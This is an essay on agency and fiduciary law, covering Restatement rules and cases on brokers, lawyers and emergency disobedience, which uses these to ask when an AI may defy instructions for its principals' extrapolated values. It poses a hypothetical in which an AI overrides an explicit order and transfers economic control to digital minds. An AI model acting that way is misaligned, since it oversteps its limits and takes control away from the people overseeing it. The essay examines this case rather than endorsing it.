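# When an agent may defy its principal: fiduciary law, agency law and AI that follows extrapolated values

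## Agents, trustees and the question of defiance

The law of agency, trusts and guardianship governs people who act for the benefit of others, such as a broker who sells a client's shares, a trustee who invests a family's money, or a guardian who picks a nursing home for someone with dementia. Most of them will eventually think that their instructions are a mistake. Courts have dealt with that situation for centuries without settling on one answer, partly because brokers, trustees and guardians have different kinds of jobs.

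### What makes someone an agent

The legal meaning of "agent" is narrower than the everyday one, which covers anyone who does things for someone else. Under section 1.01, as printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and both must assent to this. They usually need no written contract, and the label they choose does not determine whether the relationship is an agency. If a document disclaims all fiduciary duties but sets one company up to act for another under its control, a court will impose the duties anyway.

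The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which set out in short numbered rules the law that American courts have made case by case. Courts don't have to follow them, but they carry unusual weight in agency law. Deborah DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* gives three reasons: the Institute has published three Restatements on the subject (1933, 1958 and 2006), nobody has written a comprehensive American treatise since 1914, and the Restatements have brought the law of the different states closer together. DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the third Restatement. In the United Kingdom, a treatise now in its twenty-third edition fills the same role, according to DeMott and Tan's *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*.

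The principal's control over the agent is continuous. The principal can send new instructions halfway through the job and can end the agent's authority at any moment by telling the agent. This is true even if the principal promised not to, although breaking the promise may cost the principal damages. A few special powers, such as those that secure a debt, can't be revoked this way. Authority also ends when the agent has notice of the principal's death.

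*Hollingsworth v. Perry*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2013, illustrates that an agent must be subject to a principal's control. California voters had passed a ballot initiative that took away same-sex couples' right to marry, and a federal court had found it unconstitutional. The state's elected officials declined to defend it, so the initiative's proponents tried to appeal as agents of the state. The Court held that they were not agents, because no one above them could direct the litigation and they owed no fiduciary duty to the people of California. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) quotes the Court's statement that they "answer to no one". Scholars still dispute what the ruling says about who may appear in federal court, but its treatment of agency is orthodox, in that the proponents' sincere devotion to what the voters had chosen did not make them the voters' agents.

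Other fields use "agency" more loosely than the law does. Economists speak of an agency relationship wherever one person engages another to perform a service and leaves some decisions to them. Philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to have purposes and desires. DeMott and Tan add that things called "agents" in commerce may not be agents in law. Software that books flights is a likely example.

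### Fiduciaries who take no orders

Every agent is a fiduciary, but many fiduciaries are not agents. Miller argues in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* that a fiduciary is someone who exercises power over another person's practical interests, where that power derives from the legal capacity of either that person or a benefactor. An agent's power comes from the principal, who is also the person the agent should benefit, while a trustee's power usually comes from a benefactor.

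That benefactor is the settlor, who sets up the trust and transfers property to a trustee. The trustee holds and manages the property for a beneficiary under terms the settlor has written. For example, a grandmother might leave money for her grandson's education and name her solicitor as trustee. The grandson can complain to a court if the solicitor steals the money or ignores the terms, but he can't ordinarily order the solicitor to buy him a car. The grandmother's death would have ended an agent's authority, but it may be what brings the trust into operation. The Restatement recognises a hybrid, the "agent-trustee", who holds property on trust but remains under the control of the settlor or a beneficiary. The separate name suggests that a trustee is normally under little control.

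Guardians and company directors are even less like agents. A guardian makes decisions for a child, or for an adult who cannot make them, so the person with the most at stake is often the least able to give instructions. Directors owe their duties to the company, which can form a view only through people such as the directors themselves. Shareholders elect directors but do not normally tell them how to run the business from day to day.

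DeMott describes an agent as an "extension" of the principal, who carries the principal's will into dealings with other people. She describes some other types of fiduciary as a "substitute", whose task is to act in the beneficiary's best interests. An agent has to interpret an instruction as the principal would wish at the moment of acting, because the principal is still there and still in charge. A substitute may have no one to consult, and has more room to consider what would be good for the beneficiary.

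The contrast is less sharp than this, because lawyers often describe agents too as serving their principals' best interests. Sitkoff does so throughout *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*. But his explanation of why fiduciary duties exist mostly removes the conflict. A client cannot instruct an adviser in advance for every possible state of the market, and an adviser who could act only on express orders would be of little use. The duty to serve the client's best interests fills the gaps. Where the two have expressly agreed what the adviser should do in some event, their agreement prevails over the general duty. On this view, an agent looks to the principal's interests mainly where the principal has left something open.

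### What loyalty might be loyalty to

All fiduciaries owe a duty of loyalty. Miller treats it as the one duty that nobody disputes, and at a minimum it forbids fiduciaries to use their position for their own benefit or to act under a conflict of interest without consent. *Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, by DeMott, quotes the philosopher Josiah Royce, who defined loyalty in 1908 as the "thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause". But when someone works for another human being, it is not obvious what the cause is. There are at least four candidates, which are easy to confuse because they usually coincide.

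Suppose Anna tells her broker to sell her brewery shares on Monday morning. The *words* of the instruction call for that sale and nothing else.

The *wish* behind the words may be different. Anna needs cash by Friday for the deposit on a flat, and she said Monday because she thought the day made no difference. If a false rumour halves the price on Monday and the brewery is about to deny it, a sale on Tuesday would give her what she wanted.

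Anna's *interests* may differ from what she wants. The broker may believe, perhaps correctly, that the flat will ruin her and that she should keep the shares, but Anna has heard this and still wants the flat.

What Anna would want on *ideal reflection* may differ from both her present wishes and her interests. If she knew much more about the world and spent twenty years thinking about how to live, she might conclude that she ought to give most of the money to strangers. She doesn't wish that now, and it isn't in her interests, at least in the ordinary sense of what makes her own life go well. People tend to confuse ideal reflection with interests because both can override what someone has asked for, but a person's reflective values may require sacrifices that nobody looking after her interests would propose.

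The Restatement addresses the first three. Section 8.09 requires an agent to comply with lawful instructions. Section 2.01 ties an agent's actual authority to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on what the principal has conveyed. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act "loyally for the principal's benefit". None of these rules mentions what the principal would want after becoming wiser. Section 3.09 comes closest, ending authority when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal "no longer would assent". This requires a guess about what the principal would say, but the guess is about the actual principal faced with new events, and it can only remove authority.

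### Extrapolated values

The best-known statement of the fourth candidate comes from writing about artificial intelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what goal people should give a machine far more capable than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it while working on that problem at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, but says his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Arbital's later summary of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses a more everyday example: a friend asks for orange juice, there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade.

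Few people would object to either of these, since they hardly go beyond what the person wanted. Extrapolation becomes more ambitious when it corrects more than a single fact. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less of it, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it. Arbital lists three kinds of correction: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some added self-control.

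In Yudkowsky's full definition, humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. "Coherent" means that the machine acts only where these wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference in 10% of people might outweigh a faint, confused one in 60%.

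He also proposed rough measures of how far an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result, and *muddle* is self-contradiction in the person. *Distance* matters most for defiance. At short distance, people would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, they could not now understand it.

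Extrapolated values are someone else's estimate of what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Nobody can observe the improved Fred, so anyone who claims to follow his values is following a model of him.

Yudkowsky wrote that, between human beings, a helper should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky changed the rule for machines, reasoning that a genie that warns Fred and then grants him a fatal wish has not helped him either. The machine would give some weight to a person's present decision, but could override it if the person's future self would predictably be horrified. He also proposed precautions. When the extrapolation becomes chaotic, the machine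 should not guess. It should need far better evidence to steer people towards a strange outcome than to stop them from doing something they will regret, though he demoted this rule in the same essay and described the essay as already obsolete. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and decide whether to go ahead, and they would keep an off switch until the machine was irrevocably in motion. Arbital warns that the whole scheme is too difficult to be the goal of the first advanced AI.

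In Yudkowsky's proposal, the builders decide beforehand that the machine should follow extrapolated volition, so a machine that does so is not disobeying them. The harder case is when people have given an explicit instruction that conflicts with the extrapolation.

### The AI case and four answers

In one hypothetical case, an AI system has wide powers over an economy, and the people it works for have plainly told it to keep resources and decisions in human hands. The AI builds a careful model of what those people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer, and concludes that their idealized values favour ceding much of the resources and decision-making to digital minds (minds that run on computers). On reflection, they might think that such minds matter as much as humans do and could make better use of the resources. The AI has nothing to gain for itself, and its model may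 be accurate. It begins to transfer control and can defend this as serving its principals' deepest values, but the principals say that they told it not to.

Lawyers have given four main answers to when someone who acts for another may depart from their instructions. The first is that a loyal agent may carry out lawful instructions, refuse them or resign, but may not carry out a different plan. The second is that an instruction applies only as far as it serves its purpose, so an agent may depart from its terms when events defeat that purpose or an emergency leaves no time to ask. The third is that a fiduciary such as a trustee with discretion should serve the person's interests, against the person's wishes if necessary. The fourth, which courts developed for people who can no longer decide for themselves, is that the fiduciary should choose as that particular person would have chosen.

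## The view that a loyal agent obeys, refuses or resigns

The first and strictest of the four answers is the ordinary rule in American law for brokers, sales representatives and most other agents. Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency, agents must act only within their actual authority and must comply with "all lawful instructions" from the principal or from anyone the principal has designated to give them.

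An agent can break the duty to follow instructions without breaking the duty to stay within his authority, and vice versa. Suppose a collector asks a dealer to sell a painting for cash. If the dealer does nothing, he breaks only the first duty. If he sells the painting and then sells the collector's clock as well, he breaks only the second. Well-meant disobedience usually breaks both. For example, if the dealer swaps the painting for a finer one, he has failed to sell it for cash as instructed and has made a trade the collector never authorised.

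The word "lawful" qualifies only the duty to comply. If the collector tells the dealer to lie to buyers about who painted the picture, the dealer doesn't have to do it. But his authority is no wider than before, so he still can't give the painting to a museum. Section 8.09 makes no exception for lawful instructions that are foolish, wasteful or selfish. If the dealer thinks a lawful order will cost the collector a fortune, he should tell her, but the order stands until she changes it, at least when there is time to ask.

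### The December barley

An Illinois appeal court applied this rule rather severely in *McDermid v. Cotton* (1878). A client in Nebraska wanted to speculate in grain through a firm of merchants on the Chicago Board of Trade, and sent them $425 to cover possible losses. On 1 December 1877 he telegraphed them to buy 5,000 bushels each of wheat and corn when they thought the price had reached bottom. The merchants declined. They had learned from long experience that customers who left the timing to a broker would blame the broker for losses and refuse to pay. They asked for definite orders and promised to fill them.

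On 6 December the client ordered 5,000 bushels of December barley. The merchants telegraphed back the same day that they had bought barley at sixty-three and a half cents, but didn't mention the month. In a letter the next day, they explained that they had bought January barley. They thought this would save him money. Sellers were already delivering on December contracts, so he might have had to pay for the grain at once, along with insurance and interest, whereas nobody could deliver January barley until January.

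He had left home before the letter came. When he got back and read it, eleven days after his order, he refused the purchase. The price had fallen by the time the barley arrived in January, and the merchants had to sell at a loss. With their commissions, the loss came to the $425 they were holding.

The client sued and got all of it back. At the trial, the merchants offered evidence that January barley was just as good for him as December barley. The judge excluded it, and the appeal court agreed, because the client didn't have to accept something he hadn't ordered, even if it was worth more. According to the case summary in OpenJurist's *2 Ill. App*, agents who depart from their instructions are liable for any resulting loss, even if they acted "with a view to his employer's interest". If they make a profit instead, they must hand over all of it.

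Disobedience can therefore lose the agent money but not make it any, since the client keeps the gain if barley rises and the merchants pay if it falls. The agent has some protection, because a client must disown an unauthorised purchase within a reasonable time of learning about it, and so can't wait months to see which way the market goes. The court thought this client had been quick enough, especially as the merchants' telegram had led him to believe he had what he ordered.

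The merchants had a weaker case than most agents who think they know better. A few days earlier, the client had sent them the telegram about wheat and corn and a letter asking them to use their best judgment. Both offered the discretion they later claimed, but they turned it down and asked for orders. They could also have asked him about January barley before buying it. His order and their report both went by telegraph on the same day, so asking would probably have taken a few hours.

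### Why a court might ignore a good result

One reason a court would refuse even to hear evidence that the agent was right is that principals usually know more about their own affairs than their agents do. In another Illinois case, a creditor wrote to a small-town bank asking it to foreclose on a printing outfit and not to sell the equipment for less than $250. The bank passed the job to a justice of the peace, who sold everything for $12. The appeal judges presumed that principals know their own interests and aims better than an agent does, and in this case the presumption was plausible. The creditor had facilities for handling used printing equipment and preferred getting the machines back to selling them at a low price. A banker looking at the bids could not have known that without the letter.

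The trial court awarded the creditor $250, the minimum he had named, but the appeal court sent the case back because he could claim only the difference between the sale price and the equipment's fair market value. The law in these commercial cases compensates the principal for losses caused by the disobedience and treats penalties for disloyalty separately.

Principals also bear legal consequences for what their agents do. If an agent signs a contract within its authority, the principal must perform it. Employers must pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. Few people would take on these risks if the agent could ignore its instructions whenever it had a better idea.

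Excusing any agent who disobeyed for the client's good would also create a problem of proof. Every broker who lost a client's money on an unauthorised trade would claim that motive, and the court would have to work out what the broker had actually believed and what the market would otherwise have done. Sincere brokers would be a problem too, because people are rarely the best judges of an alternative they have just thought of.

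A firm rule also protects agents. The barley merchants asked for definite orders because they didn't want to be blamed for a bad guess. If a broker uses reasonable care and buys exactly what the client ordered, the client bears the loss if the price falls. An agent with general permission to improve on instructions would lose some of that protection, since a disappointed client could complain that the agent should have improved on them.

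The arguments about knowledge and proof get weaker as agents get better. If an agent has an excellent record, understands the principal's affairs thoroughly and can prove what it was thinking, letting it depart from an order is less risky. These arguments then support little more than a presumption in favour of obedience. To cover agents who are usually right, the case for obedience has to rest on something else.

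### Whose goal it is

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) provides a further argument. Robert McCoy faced the death penalty for the murder of three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed the victims when a drug deal went wrong. A court-appointed commission found him competent to stand trial. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that the only way to save McCoy's life was to admit the killings and ask the jury for mercy.

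Two weeks before the trial, English told McCoy that he would concede the murders to try to avoid a death sentence. McCoy was furious and told him not to. Two days before the trial McCoy tried to dismiss him, but the judge kept English on and told English that the trial decisions were his to make. English then told the jury that his client had committed three murders. McCoy protested to the judge and later testified that he was innocent. The jury convicted McCoy and still returned three death verdicts.

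Louisiana's highest court upheld the convictions because English had reasonably believed that an admission gave McCoy his best chance of avoiding execution. The Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse and ordered a new trial. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, accepted that English's assessment might have been reasonable, but she distinguished managing a trial from choosing its objective. Lawyers may decide which arguments to make and which evidence to object to, but clients decide whether to plead guilty, testify or appeal, and Ginsburg held that they also decide whether to maintain their innocence.

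English had assumed the goal was to keep McCoy alive. Ginsburg pointed out that a defendant might care more about avoiding the disgrace of admitting he had killed members of his family. He might also think life in prison was not worth living, and prefer a tiny chance of acquittal. English knew far more than McCoy about juries, but that gave him no special insight into which of these outcomes McCoy should prefer. This argument doesn't depend on the agent being unreliable, so it applies even to an agent much more capable than the principal.

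One objection is that McCoy may have wanted to live as much as English wanted him to, and misjudged the evidence. In that case the two men had the same goal and disagreed about a fact, and English was probably right. Ginsburg's opinion doesn't require anyone to find out whether this was so. McCoy was competent and had refused the plan after his lawyer told him about it. The majority treated that as enough to give him the right to decide about his own defence, even if his decision rested on a mistake.

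McCoy also didn't have to show that the admission had hurt him, although defendants who complain about a lawyer's errors must normally prove that the errors damaged their case. The Court held that the violation was complete as soon as the trial judge let English take over a decision that belonged to McCoy. Similarly, the barley client didn't need to prove that January barley was a worse buy.

The comparison is limited because the Court relied on the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees defendants the assistance of a lawyer, and a barley buyer has no such constitutional right. But Ginsburg also cited the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which require lawyers, and not only those in murder trials, to abide by their clients' decisions about the objectives of the representation.

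The result also depended on McCoy's objection. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer had explained a similar plan several times to a client who neither approved it nor objected. The Court held that the lawyer did not need explicit consent to go ahead. An agent whose principal stays silent has to work out what the principal would accept and can reasonably get it wrong, whereas English knew that McCoy objected.

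### Present wishes and earlier promises

DeMott argues that an agent owes loyalty to the principal's present wishes, so a new instruction prevails over an old one even if the old one was wiser. The American Law Institute's test for actual authority likewise depends on what the agent reasonably believes "at the time of taking action" about the principal's wishes. If a client gives a broker a sell order on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, the broker has no authority to sell on Wednesday, however good the reasons for the order were.

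Principals can revoke an agent's authority even if they promised not to, because section 3.10 lets them end it "notwithstanding any agreement". A client who appoints a broker "irrevocably" for five years can still dismiss the broker next week.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that tests this rule. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man she married as gone and the older man as having no power to release her from the promise. In middle age he asks her to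 consent to revoking the document.

Parfit asked whether the promise still binds her, and he thought she could plausibly feel that it did. Agency law would treat the young nobleman and the older one as the same person. Suppose the young man had simply appointed his wife as his agent to hand over the land, and told her to ignore any later change of heart. The older man would be her principal, and he could revoke her authority by telling her. The young man's instruction to ignore him would have no effect, however clearly he had foreseen the situation.

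He could bind himself in other ways. Once he owned the land, he could give it away immediately or transfer it to a trustee on terms he could not change. But then he would have given up the land, or at least his control over it, while he still wanted to. Agency law does not let him keep the land, remain the principal, and have an agent who will overrule him later.

The exception for powers that secure a debt, which the Institute calls powers "given as security", would not help him much. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell her warehouse if she fails to repay a loan. She can't cancel that power just because she has changed her mind, since it protects the lender. Under section 3.12, such a power must protect someone's title to property or secure the performance of a duty, and the owner must grant it when the title or duty arises or in exchange for something of value, so a wish to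 be generous to the peasants is not enough. If the nobleman had sold them the land and given someone the power to complete the transfer, that power might well survive his change of heart, but its holder would be protecting the buyers rather than acting as the nobleman's agent.

The young nobleman had reflected on his ideals, written them down and asked his wife to enforce them, yet an agent would still have to follow what he wanted in middle age. A helper's guess about a person's deeper values, which the person has never expressed, seems to have a weaker claim to be followed than his written ideals did. Agency law requires a decision by the actual principal, so the guess would gain no authority even if an idealised self were wiser than both the young nobleman and the older one, who merely differed from each other.

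This view assumes that the principal can still make decisions. If the principal permanently loses that capacity, an ordinary agent's authority ends once the agent has notice of the loss. The principal can prevent this by giving the agent written authority to act during incapacity, but the agent may then have nobody to obey.

### The buyer who gives to the poor

Obedience gives less guidance when the principal's instructions leave a choice open. Suppose an owner asks an agent to sell a house for the best price she can get, and two buyers make identical offers. The agent chooses one of them because he gives a lot of money to the poor. Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher who wrote about interpreting instructions, approved of this choice. His approval makes sense because the agent has to pick someone and the owner loses nothing.

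DeMott's description of the agent as an extension of the principal suggests the reply that the sale, along with any moral significance it has, belongs to the owner. The owner may not care about the poor, or may care more about a cousin who is looking for a house. An agent who uses the sale to support her own favourite causes is pursuing a purpose the owner never gave her. Section 8.05 forbids agents to use a principal's property for their own purposes or those of a third party, and an agent can have a purpose of her own without profiting from it.

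This looks too strict if the owner really is indifferent, though, and Greenawalt seems right about that narrow case. The agent could reasonably believe that the owner would accept either buyer, which would give her authority to sell to either. It would be strange to call the sale disloyal because she chose the buyer out of kindness, when choosing by coin toss would have been loyal.

It doesn't extend very far. If the charitable buyer offers a hundred dollars less, the agent no longer has a tie to break, and she would be making a donation with the owner's money. There is also no tie if the offers are equal but the owner has said she would prefer a family with children. And the agent can often phone the owner to find out whether she is indifferent before relying on it.

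### What a dissenting agent can do

An agent who thinks an instruction is wrong should normally start by explaining why. The U.S. Supreme Court expected this of McCoy's lawyer, English, even though he had to respect McCoy's decision not to admit guilt. A defence lawyer must still form a strategy, discuss it with the client and, if she thinks an admission is the best option, explain why. The Court also quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the law generally presumes defendants know their own best interests "after being fully informed". An agent who withholds a relevant fact and then obeys helps the principal less than one who argues first.

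Sometimes the argument works. The barley merchants could have told their client about the costs of December delivery, and if he had then ordered January barley himself, they would have been following his instructions. The Institute's rules on consent set out how an agent can honestly ask permission for something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as buying the principal's house. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to hear them. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A general statement that the agent may do whatever seems best would not be specific enough.

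Inside an organisation, an agent may be able to take a disagreement to someone more senior. A company can give instructions only through people, and section 8.09 requires agents to obey the people whom the principal has designated. Suppose a warehouse manager tells an employee to store fuel next to the heaters to save space. If she doubts that the company would want this, she can ask the manager's superior. She is not defying her principal, because her principal is the company and the manager only speaks for it. But if the directors confirm a lawful instruction that she still thinks is stupid, she cannot take the disagreement any higher.

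An unlawful instruction is simpler because the agent can decline it, but *McCoy* illustrates how little else the agent may do on that ground. Louisiana had argued that English had to contradict his client because lawyers may not present testimony they know to be false. The Court replied that English did not know McCoy's testimony to be false. He disbelieved the story but thought McCoy believed it. If he had known that McCoy planned to lie, the rule might have stopped him from presenting the alibi, but Louisiana could point to no rule that required him to tell the jury that his client was guilty.

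Refusing a lawful instruction is harder to justify. The court in the barley case thought that the merchants "might perhaps have declined to act at all" if they expected the order to be disastrous. But they would have been declining a new purchase, which the client could have made through another broker. An agent who has already accepted a job breaches section 8.09 if he stays in it while ignoring lawful orders. If he can't bring himself to comply, he should usually resign.

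Section 3.10 lets agents leave as freely as it lets principals dismiss them. An agent can renounce its authority even if it promised to stay, although it may have to pay for breaking the promise. The renunciation takes effect only when the principal has notice. Without notice, the principal could be left relying on someone who has stopped working for him. In the case of the printing outfit, the bank said it had written to the creditor to say that it was handing the matter over and wanted nothing more to do with it, but the two sides disputed whether the letter arrived.

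Other rules can make it harder for an agent to resign. English had asked the judge to release him if McCoy found another lawyer, and the judge refused because the trial was two days away. That left him representing a client whose defence he didn't believe in. He could still have made the prosecution prove its case without saying that McCoy was innocent. He didn't have to declare McCoy guilty against McCoy's instructions.

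### Why refusal differs from a contrary act

If an agent refuses to sell a house, the owner still has it and can reconsider, find another agent or sell it herself. If the agent sells it without her authority, she may lose it, because the buyer may have rights against her. When she has led the buyer to believe that the agent had authority, and the belief is reasonable, the sale can bind her even if she had privately told the agent not to make it. The American Law Institute calls this power to bind her apparent authority, and it can outlast the agent's actual authority. An agent who acts on a contrary plan is therefore using a power the owner created against her own decision, and she may be unable to undo the result.

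Refusal can be harmful. A surgeon's assistant who walks out halfway through an operation can do more damage than one who makes an unauthorised stitch. In markets, a day's delay can cost more than a bad trade. If the difference between refusing and acting depended on how much harm each caused, there would often be no difference.

The Illinois Supreme Court's 1883 decision in *Cothran v. Ellis* concerned a refusal of this kind. George Cothran speculated in wheat through a firm of commission merchants, who made the contracts in their own names. He said that in January 1882 they held contracts for 95,000 bushels on his behalf, which he ordered them to sell. He could have made more than $2,000 by selling then. The merchants didn't sell, the price fell, and they later sued him for their commissions and for losses they had covered. They won $2,788.63 at trial.

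The Illinois Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial because the trial judge had refused to accept that brokers in this position must obey an order to sell. The merchants argued that they had agreed only to buy wheat for Cothran, not to sell it. The court replied that agreeing to buy it implied agreeing to sell it. The contracts were in the merchants' names and Cothran didn't know who the sellers were, so he couldn't easily sell without the merchants. The court said that letting a broker tell a customer "I will not sell" would be a "monstrous doctrine", because it would leave the customer at the broker's mercy.

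The court said the merchants could have ended the agency by saying so and transferring the contracts to Cothran in a form he could use. If the contracts were impossible to transfer, the merchants had to sell when he told them to. They also couldn't avoid liability by arguing that he should have protected himself with an opposite bet on the market. If his account of the facts was right, they owed him the profit he would have made on the sale, less their commissions and other proper charges.

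This explains why the law can tolerate a refusal more easily than a contrary act, even when the refusal costs more. An agent who refuses and hands everything back has withdrawn its help and left the principal free to decide what happens, but one who refuses and keeps the wheat is deciding for the principal, as the barley merchants did when they bought for the wrong month. The more an agent controls that the principal can't easily take back, the less it can claim to be merely declining to act.

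## The view that instructions bend to purpose and emergency

Most instructions are short, and the people who give them usually think only of the most likely situations. A homeowner who goes abroad and tells the house-sitter to let nobody in isn't thinking about firefighters. If the kitchen catches fire and the house-sitter keeps them out, few people would praise her for being loyal.

She might defend opening the door by arguing that the instruction was never about firefighters, so she didn't disobey it. The American Law Institute's rules on authority support this defence. Or she might admit that she disobeyed the instruction and argue that the fire gave her the right to, a defence supported by statutes in California and a few other places.

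### Reading an instruction for its purpose

Section 2.01's test is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes. Section 2.02, which the online collection Open Casebook reprints for law students, adds the principal's purposes. It allows an agent to do whatever the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

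Suppose a farmer asks a neighbour to sell his calves at Saturday's market. She can pay the market's entry fee on his behalf, although he never mentioned one, because she can't sell the calves otherwise. If snow closes the market until Sunday and she can't reach him, she can probably sell them on Sunday, since he chose Saturday only because it was market day. Under section 2.02, her authority depends on how she understands his words and objectives when she decides how to act, so she can take account of the snow, which he didn't know about when he asked her.

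Her understanding must be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. The farmer may have secretly wanted the calves back if they didn't sell on Saturday. If nothing he said or did suggested this, she still had authority to sell them on Sunday, and the sale binds him. She can also rely on what she knows about how he uses words. If she knows that he calls all his cattle "the calves", she can reasonably read the instruction that way, even though a stranger wouldn't.

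A defender of strict obedience can accept all of this. The neighbour who sells on Sunday has followed her instructions because, sensibly understood, they allowed a sale on Sunday. The disagreement begins when an agent relies on the principal's purpose to depart from words that seem clear.

### The horse and the general

In one of DeMott's two examples of such orders, a principal tells an agent "Buy no more horses", and then a horse that the principal had been exhibiting dies. If the agent thinks the order was meant to limit how many horses the principal has, he may buy a replacement, since the principal will end up with as many as before.

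He may well be right. But the principal may have stopped buying horses because she was running out of money, in which case she doesn't want a replacement. An agent who knows a lot about horses but has never seen her accounts would miss this, however carefully he thought about the order's purpose.

In the other example, a patrol has orders to take no prisoners and comes across an unguarded enemy general. The soldiers could sensibly guess that their commander didn't want captives slowing them down and would make an exception for a general. But the commander might know that this general is secretly arranging to surrender. Or the commander might be planning a surprise attack, which the general's disappearance would give away. He would have had good reason not to tell the patrol about either, because the enemy might capture and question the soldiers.

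In both cases the agent knows something that the principal didn't know when giving the order, and the principal knows something that the agent doesn't. Agents can easily overlook what the principal knows. The soldiers, for example, can see the general but not the commander's plans. An order without reasons could mean that the principal never thought about exceptions, or had reasons and kept them private.

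Greater intelligence helps only partly. A very capable agent could estimate how often principals have hidden reasons for orders like this one and notice clues that an ordinary agent would miss, but it couldn't deduce the owner's finances from the death of a horse.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can ask and how much harm a mistake could do. The horse buyer can telephone. If nobody answers, waiting may mean an empty stall at one show, whereas buying a horse the owner can't afford is harder to undo. The patrol may have only minutes, so it has a better excuse for deciding alone, but capturing the wrong general could ruin a campaign. The Restatement's test of reasonable belief allows for these considerations but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

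### California's power to disobey

A California statute supports the house-sitter's other defence. Section 2320, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, gives an agent "power to disobey instructions" when disobedience is clearly in the principal's interest and there isn't time to communicate with the principal. The agent can use this defence without claiming that the instruction meant something else.

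California enacted the rule in 1872, according to Justia's *CA Civ Code § 2320* (2011), but the rule didn't originate there. The history note in Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2023) traces Montana's version to the California section and to section 1238 of the Field Civil Code. The lawyer David Dudley Field drafted that code for New York, which never adopted it, but several western states and territories borrowed from it. South Dakota's version dates to 1877, according to the South Dakota Legislature's *Agent's power to disobey instructions*. North Dakota has almost the same wording in section 3-02-09 of its code. The US territory of Guam has a section that matches California's word for word and cites it as the source, according to PolicyRisk's *Agent Disobeying Instructions*.

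The emergency power covers only "the subject of the agency". If a warehouse is flooding, an art dealer could move a client's painting out of it even though she told him to leave it there, but he would have no power over her car.

Disobedience must also be "clearly" in the principal's interest, which rules out close calls. The barley merchants had a plausible commercial argument, but many reasonable traders might have disagreed with them. The section refers to what is in the principal's interest, not what the agent believes is, so an agent who sincerely guesses wrong may get no protection. A court might judge him by what he could have known at the time, but the text doesn't require it to.

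It is less clear whether an agent may disobey instructions for the sake of a profit. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a modern textbook chapter, describes a general emergency power that lets agents do what is reasonably necessary to prevent "substantial loss". That would cover saving a warehouse of grain from a fire but not buying a bargain. The California section contains no such limit, so a large and certain gain might count. But few gains are both certain and about to vanish, and agents often wrongly believe they have found one.

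The word "interest" is harder to apply when a principal's financial interest conflicts with her wishes. Suppose a client tells her broker never to sell the shares her father left her, whatever happens to the price. The company begins to collapse while she is on a long flight. Selling would clearly be in her financial interest, but she foresaw a fall in the price and decided to keep the shares anyway. Under the Restatement, the broker would have no authority to sell, because he couldn't reasonably believe she wanted him to.

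If "interest" in section 2320 meant only money, the broker could sell. A broader reading, which includes what the client cares about, fits the rest of the section better. The agent has to communicate with the principal whenever there is time, which would be pointless if her answer made no difference. The power to disobey seems to exist because the agent can't find out what the principal would decide, but the broker already knows what the client would decide.

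The section gives agents a power to disobey but doesn't require them to use it. Some old American textbooks went further. According to Chest of Books' *Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions*, an agent who can't reach the principal in an emergency may have a duty to disobey. For example, if a principal orders deposits in a bank he believes is sound, and the agent learns that the bank is failing and has no time to ask, the agent may have a duty not to deposit the money. An agent under this duty may be liable for following his instructions as well as for breaking them.

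### No time to ask

Section 2320 is narrow mainly because of its requirement about time. It applies to an agent who can't get an answer from his principal, but not to one who dislikes the answer he got. Robert McCoy had already rejected his lawyer's plan, so a rule like California's wouldn't have allowed the lawyer to admit McCoy's guilt, even if doing so had clearly been in McCoy's interest. The barley merchants couldn't have relied on it either, because they could have sent a telegram.

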